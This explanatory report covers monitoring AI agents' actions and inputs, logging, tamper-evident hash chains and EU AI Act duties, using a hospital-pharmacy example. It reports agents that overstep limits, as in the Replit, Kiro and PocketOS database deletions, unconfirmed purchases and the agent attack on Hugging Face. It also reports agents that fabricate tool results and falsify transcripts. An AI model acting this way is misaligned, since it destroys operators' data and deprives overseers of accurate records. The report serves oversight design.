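# Overseeing autonomous AI agents by monitoring their actions and the quality of their input data

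## What overseers can learn from an agent's actions and from its inputs

An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are software that lets it read or change things outside itself. Companies use agents to write code, manage databases and place orders, often without a person approving each step. The overseer, the person who is still accountable for the results, can monitor what the agent does and check what it reads. Both are necessary because an agent that follows every rule can still do harm if its data is outdated, incomplete or mislabelled.

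Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an agent to reorder medicines. Every night the agent reads a stock table, a supplier price list and a drug register, which lists the products the hospital may buy and marks those that need a pharmacist's signature. When the stock of a medicine falls below its reorder level, the agent orders enough to bring it back to a target. It may spend up to £5,000 on an order without approval. One night the stock table shows 140 packs of the antibiotic amoxicillin, which has a reorder level of 200 and a target of 500. The agent finds a supplier at £1.20 a pack and orders 360 packs for £432.

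A tool call is one request by the agent to outside software, together with the response. The agent made four tool calls for the amoxicillin order: three queries and the order itself. The trace is the ordered record of the whole run, linking each step to the steps and data that led to it. An action monitor is a rule, statistical test or model that examines the agent's tool calls and flags some of them. A very simple monitor would be a rule that flags every order above £5,000. An input check tests the data the agent reads, regardless of what the agent then does with it.

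Input checks cover three properties: freshness, completeness and classification. Data is fresh if it still matches the current state of what it describes, so a month-old price is fresh if the supplier has not changed it. Data is complete if all the records and fields the task needs have arrived. Classification is the label that records the data's kind, its sensitivity or how much its source should be trusted. If the drug register lists morphine as an ordinary product, the agent will order it without the required signature, even if every number in the order is correct.

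The inputs include more than the three tables. Practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) counted an agent's retained memory among the data whose quality matters. One, a data architect, described a coding agent that responded strangely until someone cleared its corrupted memory and reloaded the codebase. The response to an action is also an input. Suppose the supplier's system accepts the amoxicillin order but the confirmation times out. The agent treats the timeout as a failure and orders again, and 720 packs arrive. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies this kind of fault and proposes checking whether the first attempt took effect before retrying.

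### Four cases

In this section, inputs are sound if they are fresh, complete and correctly classified for the task. An action is proper if it keeps to the agent's instructions and permissions and fits the data the agent read. "Proper" therefore describes the step from data to action, regardless of the outcome. These two distinctions give four cases.

In the table below, the person who sees only the actions can see the agent's requests and the figures it used, but cannot tell whether the figures are true. The person who sees only the inputs can compare the stock table with the shelves, but does not know what the agent ordered.

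| Case | In the pharmacy | Seen from the actions alone | Seen from the inputs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound input, proper action | 140 packs on the shelf; the agent orders 360 | The order fits the figures | The table is in order |
| Defective input, proper action | A delivery of 400 came yesterday but the table still shows 140; the agent orders 360 | The order fits the figures | The table is out of date |
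| Sound input, improper action | 140 packs on the shelf; the agent orders 3,600 | The order is ten times too large for the figures | The table is in order |
| Defective input, improper action | 540 packs on the shelf, 140 in the table; the agent orders 3,600 | The order is ten times too large, and the table looks innocent | The table is out of date, and the order goes unseen |

An overseer who sees only the agent's actions can't distinguish a good order from one based on a stale table, and an overseer who sees only the inputs can't tell whether the agent placed a sensible order or an absurd one. Someone with only one view may also find one fault, stop looking, and miss another. For example, a pharmacist who cancels the order for 3,600 packs and corrects the agent's arithmetic, but doesn't notice the stale table, will get an order for 360 packs the next night even though 540 are still on the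 shelf.

The stale table can also cause the opposite error. If it still shows 450 packs after a ward has taken most of them, the agent places no order. An action monitor then has no order to examine, and the shortage goes unnoticed until the shelf is empty.

### Whether the agent would notice

All this would matter less if agents caught bad data themselves. The evidence so far suggests that they often don't.

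A small pilot in *SARC-DQ* (2026) tested a problem similar to the pharmacy's. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, had to decide how much stock to buy for a single period. The cheapest choice depended on the unit price. The experimenters gave the agent out-of-date prices and compared its orders with those it placed under identical conditions with the right price. The agent acted on the stale price 42% of the time and never explicitly flagged the data. An ideal buyer with no access to the metadata (the details that accompany a figure, such as its date) acted on the stale price 43% of the time.

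The pilot then tested whether the agent's transcripts could be used to tell faulty runs from clean ones. A search for telltale markers scored 0.505 and a second model acting as judge scored 0.500, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. In the transcripts, then, the case in the table's second row looked like the case in the first.

An earlier version of the same agent was never misled by the stale price, because its orders barely responded to price at all, and it did badly on clean data too. Making the agent competent also made it vulnerable, which is some reason to doubt that better models will remove the problem by themselves. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one model, one task and 100 scored pairs. The experimenters had rejected an intermediate run before this one because they could score only 5 of its 100 pairs.

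In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents noticed three quite different faults at nearly the same rate when an error message came with them. When a tool returned a corrupted value without a message, the rate was 32 percentage points lower. Recovery after a corrupted value did not differ measurably from clean runs in that experiment, so an unnoticed fault does not necessarily ruin the task. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently asserting a result it had never obtained. This happened when the agent accepted the faulty data on first seeing it, before it had retried anything or lost track of its goal.

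Adding a second model to review an agent's answers helps little if that model has no independent evidence to check them against. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with API responses that look successful but do not answer the request. A judge model without independent evidence left about 70% of answers wrong, and letting it block answers instead of only advising the agent made almost no difference.

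A silent failure is a fault that raises no error, so the run looks successful. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, adds the condition that nobody has adequately disclosed the limitation to the agent or user downstream. An outdated pharmacy stock table labelled "last updated three days ago" would not meet this condition, because the label lets the pharmacist or the agent allow for the table's age.

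### The Amazon outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had several outages in early March 2026. During one six-hour outage, which Amazon attributed to a software deployment, customers could not check out or see prices. The Financial Times then reported on a meeting Amazon had called to discuss the outages. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), Fortune's account of that report, internal documents described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" (meaning that a single fault did widespread damage) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

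Amazon published a rebuttal saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI", saying that its own systems had allowed an engineering team's user error to have a broader impact than it should have. The company said it had updated its internal guidance, and it denied that its cloud business, AWS, was involved.

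Press accounts differ from this on how large a part AI played and on what Amazon did next. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relayed two of them. The Financial Times, which had viewed two versions of the document for the meeting, reported that the first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter, and that this reference had disappeared before the meeting. CNBC reported a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, conceded that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* repeated the claim that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement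 and that the Financial Times has since corrected some of its first assertions.

None of these accounts contradicts the story of the wiki, but that story rests on a sentence or two in a statement Amazon wrote to defend its tools. In it, Amazon did not say which outage it was, what the wiki page contained or how old the page was. It is also unclear from the statement whether the tool faithfully passed on an obsolete instruction, in which case only the input was defective, or drew a wrong conclusion from it, in which case the action was faulty too.

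A monitor on the AI tool's actions would probably have detected little, because the tool only read an internal page and answered a question, and an engineer did the rest. A check on the page's age could have flagged it before the advice reached anybody.

Calling the incident "unrelated to AI" is defensible in a narrow sense, because an engineer who read the same page without AI help might have made the same mistake. Better containment would have kept the damage small in both cases. But it would only limit the damage from the next outdated page, not stop that page from misleading another person or AI agent.

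### Permitted actions and accurate data

An agent's action can be permitted and still be wrong. The order for 3,600 packs of amoxicillin costs £4,320 at £1.20 a pack, which is under the pharmacy's limit. The agent was allowed to place it, but the order is ten times too large. The limit defines which orders the overseer will let the agent place without asking, and these include most of the wrong orders one can think of as well as all the right ones.

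Amazon had an earlier dispute about this. In December 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon called this user error and blamed misconfigured access controls. It said the event had affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The two accounts differ on whether the agent was to blame. In both, however, the controls allowed a change that nobody should have made, and a log that recorded only whether the agent had permission would not have revealed a problem.

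Overseers also cannot tell whether an agent's reasoning is still sound just by checking that its actions are permitted. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rates damage from drone images during an emergency. After some hours, its ratings drift away from those of human assessors, while its reported confidence stays high. The agent is permitted to make each rating, so only a comparison with its earlier behaviour or with the human ratings would reveal the problem.

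An agent can also make mistakes with accurate data, because it has to pick the right data and understand them. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) points out that an agent can run a valid query and still misunderstand which part of a database the task called for. Suppose the pharmacy's stock table has one column for packs on the shelf and another for packs already promised to the wards, both correct and up to date. An agent that reads the wrong column will place a mistaken order, but the order will be modest and well-formed, so neither a spending rule nor an input check will flag it.

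Sometimes an agent has the right information and acts against it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Better input data would not have prevented either action.

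### From signals to a judgement

Real monitors and checks are also sometimes wrong. A false alarm is a flag on a correct action or input. If the pharmacy orders five times its usual amount of an antiviral during a flu outbreak, a monitor that compares each order with past ones will flag it, even though the order is correct. A miss is a faulty action or input that no check flagged, such as the £4,320 order that was too small to trigger the spending rule.

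When the agent orders 360 packs because the stock table is stale, the action monitor is correct not to flag the order. It tests only whether the action was proper, and it was. The overseer would be wrong to treat the absence of a flag as evidence about the stock table.

The overseer needs to estimate how likely the agent's action or result is to be right, given the signals available. This reliability judgement depends on how common each of the four cases is and how often the checks err. It concerns one order on one night, so the agent's general record can only be a starting point. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* warns that even repeated success does not establish that an agent follows a reliable strategy.

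Published reliability scores have a similar gap. Rabanser and colleagues measured whether 15 models behave consistently, withstand disturbances, know when they are likely to fail, and limit the harm when they do. The study found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. But the disturbances it used were timeouts, malformed or error responses, reworded instructions, and format changes that kept the meaning. None of these covers a stock figure that arrives promptly and in the right format but is three days out of date, so an agent could do well on all of those tests and still order 360 packs too many.

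## Recording what the agent read and did

When 360 surplus packs of amoxicillin arrive, the pharmacist has to find out what the agent read as well as what it ordered. Running the agent again won't settle this, because the stock table has probably changed and, as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out, an agent given the same task twice may do different things. The pharmacy therefore needs a log, a record that software writes while the agent is working.

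### What each entry contains

A log entry for a tool call should identify the run, the agent and the agent's version. It should also give the time, the tool, the arguments (the values the agent sent), the response, the authority the agent used and the result in the outside system.

Some of these fields are included to reveal faults that a bare list of calls would hide. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) surveys what goes wrong in agent systems, including malformed arguments, misuse of credentials delegated to the agent, and actions under an unverified identity. An overseer can find malformed arguments only if the log records them exactly as the agent sent them, and misused credentials only if it records which account the agent used.

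The survey also warns that a completed task is not necessarily a successful one, so the entry needs both a response and a result. The supplier's reply "accepted" is the response, and the order that then exists in the supplier's system is the result. If the confirmation times out, an order may exist without a response, so the recording software should look up the order instead of relying on the reply.

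An entry for the amoxicillin order could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run | Night of 6 October 2026, run 1 |
| Agent | Pharmacy reorder agent, version 14 |
| Time | Request at 02:11:40, response at 02:11:42 |
| Tool | Supplier's ordering system, "place order" |
| Arguments | Amoxicillin, 360 packs at £1.20, total £432 |
| Response | Accepted, order number 88213 |
| Authority used | Pharmacy's ordering account, orders up to £5,000 without approval |
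| Result in the supplier's system | Lookup at 02:12:10 found one open order, 88213, for 360 packs |

Everything in this entry is in order, even if the stock table was wrong. To make the quality of the inputs checkable later, the entry also has to describe the data behind the order:

| Field | Stock table | Supplier price list | Drug register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Hospital stock database | File from the supplier | Hospital register |
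| Version or hash | Hash 7c1e… | List 212 | Edition 41 |
| Time written | 3 October, 18:00 | 5 October, 09:00 | 1 October, 12:00 |
| Time read | 6 October, 02:10 | 6 October, 02:10 | 6 October, 02:11 |
| Number of records | 1,912 | 1,640 | 2,075 |
| Labels | Internal, stock count | External, prices | Internal, amoxicillin needs no signature |

Suppose 400 packs arrived on 5 October. A pharmacist who compares the delivery note with this entry can see that the stock figure is older than the delivery. If the entry didn't show when the figure was written, the pharmacist would know only that the agent had read "140", and would have to guess whether the table was out of date or somebody had miscounted the shelf.

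A hash is a short value that a program computes from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different hash. The pharmacist can use it to confirm that a saved copy of the stock table is the one the agent read. The table can't be recreated from the hash, so the pharmacy has to keep a copy too.

### Linking steps across tools and agents

The agent's four tool calls for the order go to several systems, each of which may keep its own log. To reconstruct one run, an overseer needs an identifier that appears in all of the logs.

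OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. It records each operation as a "span" with a start and an end. Every span carries its own identifier, the identifier of its parent (the span that started it), and the identifier of the whole trace. When one program calls another, it sends the trace and parent identifiers with the request, and the receiving program attaches them to its spans. If the reorder agent asks another agent to compare prices, that agent's tool calls appear as a branch of the same trace.

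This works only if every system passes the identifiers on. The supplier's ordering system may drop them, in which case the pharmacy has to match its records to the supplier's by order number.

OpenTelemetry has also drafted conventions for AI agents. They distinguish between an agent's run, a model call and a tool call, and give standard names to details such as the agent's identity and the tool. The versions published during 2025 were still marked as in development, so names could change between releases. Recording a tool's arguments and results was optional, because they can be long and contain sensitive data. A pharmacy that kept the default settings could therefore have a complete tree of tool calls that didn't show how many packs the agent had ordered. The conventions also had no standard field for when the data was last updated, so the pharmacy would have to add its own.

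Parent identifiers show which operation started which, but not which data an action relied on. The agent's run is the parent of all four calls, so the order appears beside the stock query in the tree, not under it. OpenTelemetry also allows links between spans, so the pharmacy can link the order to the three reads. But these links show only that the agent had the stock figure when it placed the order. The pharmacy still has to infer that the figure determined the quantity, which is fairly safe here because 500 minus 140 is 360.

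### Fragmented logs and limited visibility

Practitioners say that joining up logs is difficult. A March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, collects such difficulties. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from its AI consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of over 250.) The center's staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops and papers into themes.

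The report is a useful catalogue of problems, but it doesn't measure how common they are or how much harm they do. The organisers did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes. The literature review stopped at June 2025 and may be out of date, because AI agents are changing quickly.

Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring whether a system maintains consistent service. Workshop participants described trouble logging systems whose components run in different places, and one paper in the review argued that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. Clocks that disagree cause a related problem. If the stock database's clock runs five minutes slow, an update made at 02:12 will carry the time 02:07, and an overseer may wrongly conclude that the agent saw it at 02:10. Rao and colleagues' support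 for this barrier is fairly thin, since the workshops and the literature both covered this kind of monitoring less than most others.

Participants also complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data, or which AI tools employees were using on personal accounts. According to papers in the review, developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information, and privacy law or promises to customers may stop them from sharing activity logs. In one exercise, several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to training data samples, and the team without that access failed.

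The pharmacy, for example, can record that its supplier's price list arrived at 09:00 on 5 October, but it can't tell when the supplier last revised the price of amoxicillin unless the supplier includes that date.

### Why the recorder should sit outside the agent

A language model uses the supplier's system through other software. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this process under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured request. A client program passes the request to a server, which runs the tool and returns the result. A recorder between the client and the server can copy both the request and the result, so the record does not depend on what the model later writes about them.

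The agent must not be able to bypass the recorder. The pharmacy can ensure this by storing the password for the ordering account in the recorder, so that no order can reach the supplier by another route. It should also deny the agent permission to edit or delete log entries.

The agent's own account of its work is weaker evidence, because the model that made a mistake also describes it. An agent that reads the wrong column of the stock table will probably report that it checked the stock on the shelf. If a query failed and the agent made up a result, as in the faulty-tool experiments described earlier, a pharmacist who relied on that result would believe the query had succeeded.

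The agent's account is still worth keeping, since a list of tool calls won't show what the agent was trying to do. But the log should mark it as the agent's statement and store it separately from what the recorder captured.

### What outside investigators could establish

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then used the records to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning during a run.

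The investigators used these records to establish that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They also worked out the order of the main events, although they had to reconstruct the timestamps, which may contain small errors. The recorded reasoning gave them evidence about why agents joined in.

A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data, and METR could not explain why many agents' runs ended at about the same time on 12 July. There was so much data that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained passages that agents had successfully falsified, though all the falsification it saw was small in scale. Such falsification is a strong reason to compare transcripts with records the agent cannot alter,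 such as the log of the system that received its requests.

METR's investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI set the period they could examine, supplied the datasets and could redact any non-public information. When METR noted that its data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it a more comprehensive set of transcripts. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it points out. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It did not check the claims in OpenAI's report on the incident.

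METR wants later investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants answered, including which safeguards were active and whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A log of tool calls would help investigators reconstruct the sequence of events, but they would need the developer's training records to find a cause in training.

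### Making later changes detectable

Suppose the agent orders 3,600 packs, and someone later edits the log to read 360. A hash chain makes this kind of change detectable. For each new entry, the recorder computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the new entry, $h_{n-1}$ is the hash stored with the entry before it, $\|$ joins the two, and $H$ is the hash function. If somebody changes entry 4, its stored hash no longer matches. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every hash from entry 4 to the end of the log, because the recorder uses each hash to compute the next.

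Somebody who controls the whole log can rewrite or remove entries and recalculate the hashes to hide the change. The recorder should therefore send the latest hash and the number of entries to a party with no access to the log, such as the hospital's auditor. If the auditor receives them every hour, nobody can rewrite or remove older entries without creating a mismatch with the auditor's records. Entries from the last hour can still be changed undetected, so shortening the interval reduces the risk.

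A hash chain can reveal damage but can't repair it, so the pharmacy also needs a backup. The chain doesn't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. Checking it won't reveal that the stock table listed 140 packs when there were 540 on the shelf, or that an agent falsified a transcript before the recorder stored it.

Permanent logs can also conflict with a duty to delete personal data. One solution is to store the sensitive text separately and put only its hash in the chain. The hospital can then delete the text and leave the chain intact. It should add a random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise someone could hash likely patient names until one matched.

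### How much to record

The simplest policy is to record everything. For the pharmacy, this would take little storage. If the agent makes 600 tool calls a night and each entry takes 5 kilobytes, the log will grow by about 1.1 gigabytes a year. A 50-megabyte copy of the tables every night would add about 18 gigabytes a year. Agents that process video, or that work on one task for days, produce far more data. Participants in the NIST workshops complained about the cost of comprehensive monitoring, especially for long agent tasks, and some said that companies may skip monitoring because of it.

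Sampling reduces the cost by keeping records of only some runs. If the pharmacy keeps records of a random tenth of its nightly runs, it can still estimate how often the stock table is out of date. But when a pharmacist asks about one order, there is a 90% chance that no record exists. Some systems wait until a run has finished and keep its record only if the run contained an error or took unusually long. This is a poor rule for finding bad inputs, because an agent can act on bad data without raising an error.

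Privacy is a stronger objection to full logging than storage. Stock counts identify nobody, but if the agent also read prescriptions, the log would contain patients' names and medicines. Removing the names may not be enough. Rao and colleagues cite research that found that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help a third party identify its user, even if the identifier in the record revealed nothing.

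Logging can also slow the agent down. If the recorder saves each entry before forwarding the request, every call takes slightly longer, and the agent has to stop when the log is unavailable. If the recorder forwards the request first, a crash before the entry is saved can leave the request unrecorded.

For the pharmacy, a sensible compromise is to record every order before sending it, since a short delay at two in the morning does no harm. The recorder can save entries for reads slightly later, but it should keep the source, version, times, record count and labels for every read. The pharmacy can then keep the text of only a sample of long documents, or delete the text early. The weakness is that investigators won't be able to reconstruct a fault in text that has been deleted.

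### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

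An EU hospital's reorder agent would probably fall outside the high-risk class. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, states that a system intended only for purposes such as automation or service efficiency does not perform a safety function. The agent could be high-risk if it also helped decide which patients received a scarce medicine. Even where the duties do not apply, they are a useful minimum standard for a log.

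The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the amended text, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they are as follows:

- **Article 12 (logging).** The system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
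- **Article 14 (human oversight).** The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it.
- **Article 19 (retention by providers).** Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
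- **Article 26 (deployers).** Deployers must keep the logs under their control on the same terms. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines one, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.

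Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, but it does not mention whether the data is up to date or complete. Elsewhere, the Act requires training, validation and testing data sets to be as complete and free of errors as possible, but this duty does not extend to the data a system reads in daily use. A three-day-old stock table, for example, is still relevant, and it is hard to say what "representative" would mean for it.

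Article 12 is similarly general. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include, among other things, the reference database checked and the input data that led to a match. Other high-risk systems could plausibly comply without recording the source, version and age of each input.

The six-month minimum may also be too short. If the pharmacy counts its shelves once a year, it could discover a surplus after the relevant entries are gone. Another difficulty is that each party has to keep only the part of the trace "under their control", and the hospital, the agent's supplier and the company behind the language model may each hold part of it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in information between these parties, and that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems that work largely without people.

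None of these four articles applies yet. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the regulation, the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the Annex III areas and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I. A system already in use before the relevant date will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

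## Checking the agent's actions

The pharmacy's spending limit would not stop the agent from ordering 3,600 packs of amoxicillin instead of 360. To catch such an order, the pharmacy can use a more precise rule, a statistical comparison with earlier orders, or a language model that reads the trace. These monitors differ in what else they catch, what they cost and how long they take.

### Fixed rules

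A rule-based monitor checks a tool call and its arguments against conditions written in advance. It reads the product, quantity, price and account from the request, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. A rule that recomputes the quantity is better than the spending limit. The target is 500 packs and the table lists 140, so the agent should order 500 − 140 = 360, and the rule flags any other number.

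The rule should read the shelf column of the stock table itself instead of reusing the agent's figure. If the agent has read the wrong column, the rule will then get a different quantity and flag the order, whereas reusing the agent's figure would repeat the mistake.

Rules that check amounts are especially worth writing. Rabanser and colleagues tested models on simulated airline customer service and used another model to look for policy breaches. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common breach across all the models, and simple arithmetic can catch many of them.

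A rule uses almost no computing power and runs in a fraction of a second, or a little longer if it has to query a database. Most of the work is in writing the rules and keeping them up to date. If the hospital raises the amoxicillin target to 800 and nobody updates the rule, it will flag every correct order. Rules also cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw. For example, the recomputation rule will approve an order for exactly 360 packs even if the delivery address is wrong.

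### Comparison with earlier runs

A statistical monitor flags actions that are unusual for the agent. One common method is the z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the average of a reference group:

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

Here $x$ is the new value, $\bar{x}$ is the group's average and $s$ is its standard deviation. Suppose the pharmacy's last nine amoxicillin orders were for 330, 340, 350, 350, 360, 370, 370, 380 and 390 packs. The average is 360 and the standard deviation is about 19.4, so an order for 3,600 packs has a z-score of about 167. A monitor that flags scores above 3 will catch it.

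This works only if the reference group excludes the new order. With the order included, the average rises to 684 and the standard deviation to about 1,025, so the score falls to 2.85. No value in a group of ten can score higher than that, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, describe a monitoring method based on z-scores. They exclude a run from the reference group when comparing it with other runs, but include a document when comparing it with others in the same run. The threshold is 2 for most measures and 3 for timing. With only about ten documents in a run, a document included in its own reference group cannot reach a z-score of 3, which may explain why the one monitor that always used that threshold reported nothing in 220 runs.

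Statistical monitors can catch changes that nobody thought to write a rule about, such as an agent that starts retrying its queries or calling a tool it has rarely used. They miss errors within the normal range, such as an order for 380 packs instead of 360, which has a z-score of only 1. They also miss errors the agent has always made, because those errors are part of the history. If the shelf is empty and the agent correctly orders 500 packs, the z-score of about 7 triggers a false alarm.

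The calculation uses little computing power and gives an immediate result for a single order. But it needs a history, which a new version of the agent or a change of season can make misleading. Gradual changes take longer to detect because the monitor needs enough runs to distinguish them from chance.

Some monitors combine many measures. Liu (2026), in *ADE-PRF*, merges 20 signals, including tool-call frequency and retry patterns, into one health score from 0 to 100 and forecasts it eight hours ahead. Liu reports that 99.65% of forecasts came within 10 points of the later score, but the score ranged over only about 39 points, which made close forecasts easier. The result also doesn't show that the score predicts failures, and the 15-day trial identified only two episodes of degradation.

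### A model that reads the trace

For a model-based monitor, the pharmacy gives a language model the agent's instructions, the trace and a list of things to look for. Rabanser and colleagues used a prompt like this to judge their customer service agents. They instructed the model to assess whether the agent had broken each constraint, quote the evidence, rate the severity and explain its answer. They also instructed it to consider the context, so that cancelling a booking would not count as a breach if the customer had asked for it.

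For the order of 3,600 packs, the model could compare the quantity with the target and the stock. It could also notice problems that no rule covers, such as the agent ignoring a supplier's note that a batch had been recalled. But a model can overlook a detail in a long trace, accept a plausible but wrong explanation, or reach a different verdict on a second reading.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Boston and colleagues cite research in which model judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, although the order and length of the answers biased the judges. But choosing between answers is a different task from finding a bad tool call. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their model judge has reliability problems of its own and leave human validation to future work.

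A model also needs more time and computation than a rule because it has to process the trace, and both increase with the length of the run. If the pharmacy's agent places 150 orders a night and each review takes ten seconds, reviewing them in sequence takes 25 minutes. That is acceptable overnight, but a customer waiting for a reply would notice the delay. The pharmacy could save time and computation by running rules on every order and the model only on those that are large, unusual or hard to reverse.

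### Before, during or after the action

A check before an action holds the request until the check has finished. The recorder is a good place for this check because the agent can reach the supplier only through it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, which can stop the action. If the monitor emails the pharmacist about the 3,600 packs but the recorder forwards the order anyway, the pharmacy has only an advisory review.

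A check during a run can catch harm that builds up over several actions. Ten orders of £4,320 each would pass the £5,000 limit individually but cost £43,200 together. If the pharmacy also limits the night's total to £20,000, the monitor will stop the fifth order, but the agent will already have placed four.

Checks after a run can use the most evidence, including the whole trace, the outcome and other runs. They don't slow the agent down, but they come too late to prevent the action. They suit actions the pharmacy can reverse cheaply, for example when the supplier accepts cancellations until six in the morning.

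Actions that can't be undone have to be checked first. These include permanently deleting data, sending patients' details to an outsider and making most payments. If the check is unavailable, the recorder should block requests for these actions, but it can usually let a routine stock query through. Blocking has risks too, since a ward may run out of an urgent medicine while the order waits for a pharmacist.

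Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the threshold for intervening could depend on how critical the task is, whether the action is reversible and how much risk has accumulated during the session. They propose this for research and did not test it.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident, based on a post by the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, and an interview with him. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a test copy of a system, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

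To do so, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that software uses to send commands to another system. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the token was meant only for adding and removing web domains, and Crane did not know that it also allowed deletions. Railway's system did not require confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the backups on the same volume.

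Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reported Crane's statement that the latest recoverable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that Railway later recovered the data. Most of the published story comes from Crane, who blamed both Cursor and Railway, but Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found a token on disk and that the deletion ran immediately.

A rule could have caught this by holding any request to delete a volume unless a person had approved that specific deletion. Another rule could have flagged the use of a domain-management token to delete storage. A statistical monitor might have flagged the deletion as unusual, and a model reading the trace might have flagged a problem earlier, when the agent searched an unrelated file for credentials. But with so little time, any of these checks would have helped only if the request had to wait for the result.

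PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but neither stopped it. Jarmak points out that a warning in a prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That statement is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but an action monitor would not need the reason, because the token and the delete command were enough to justify holding the request.

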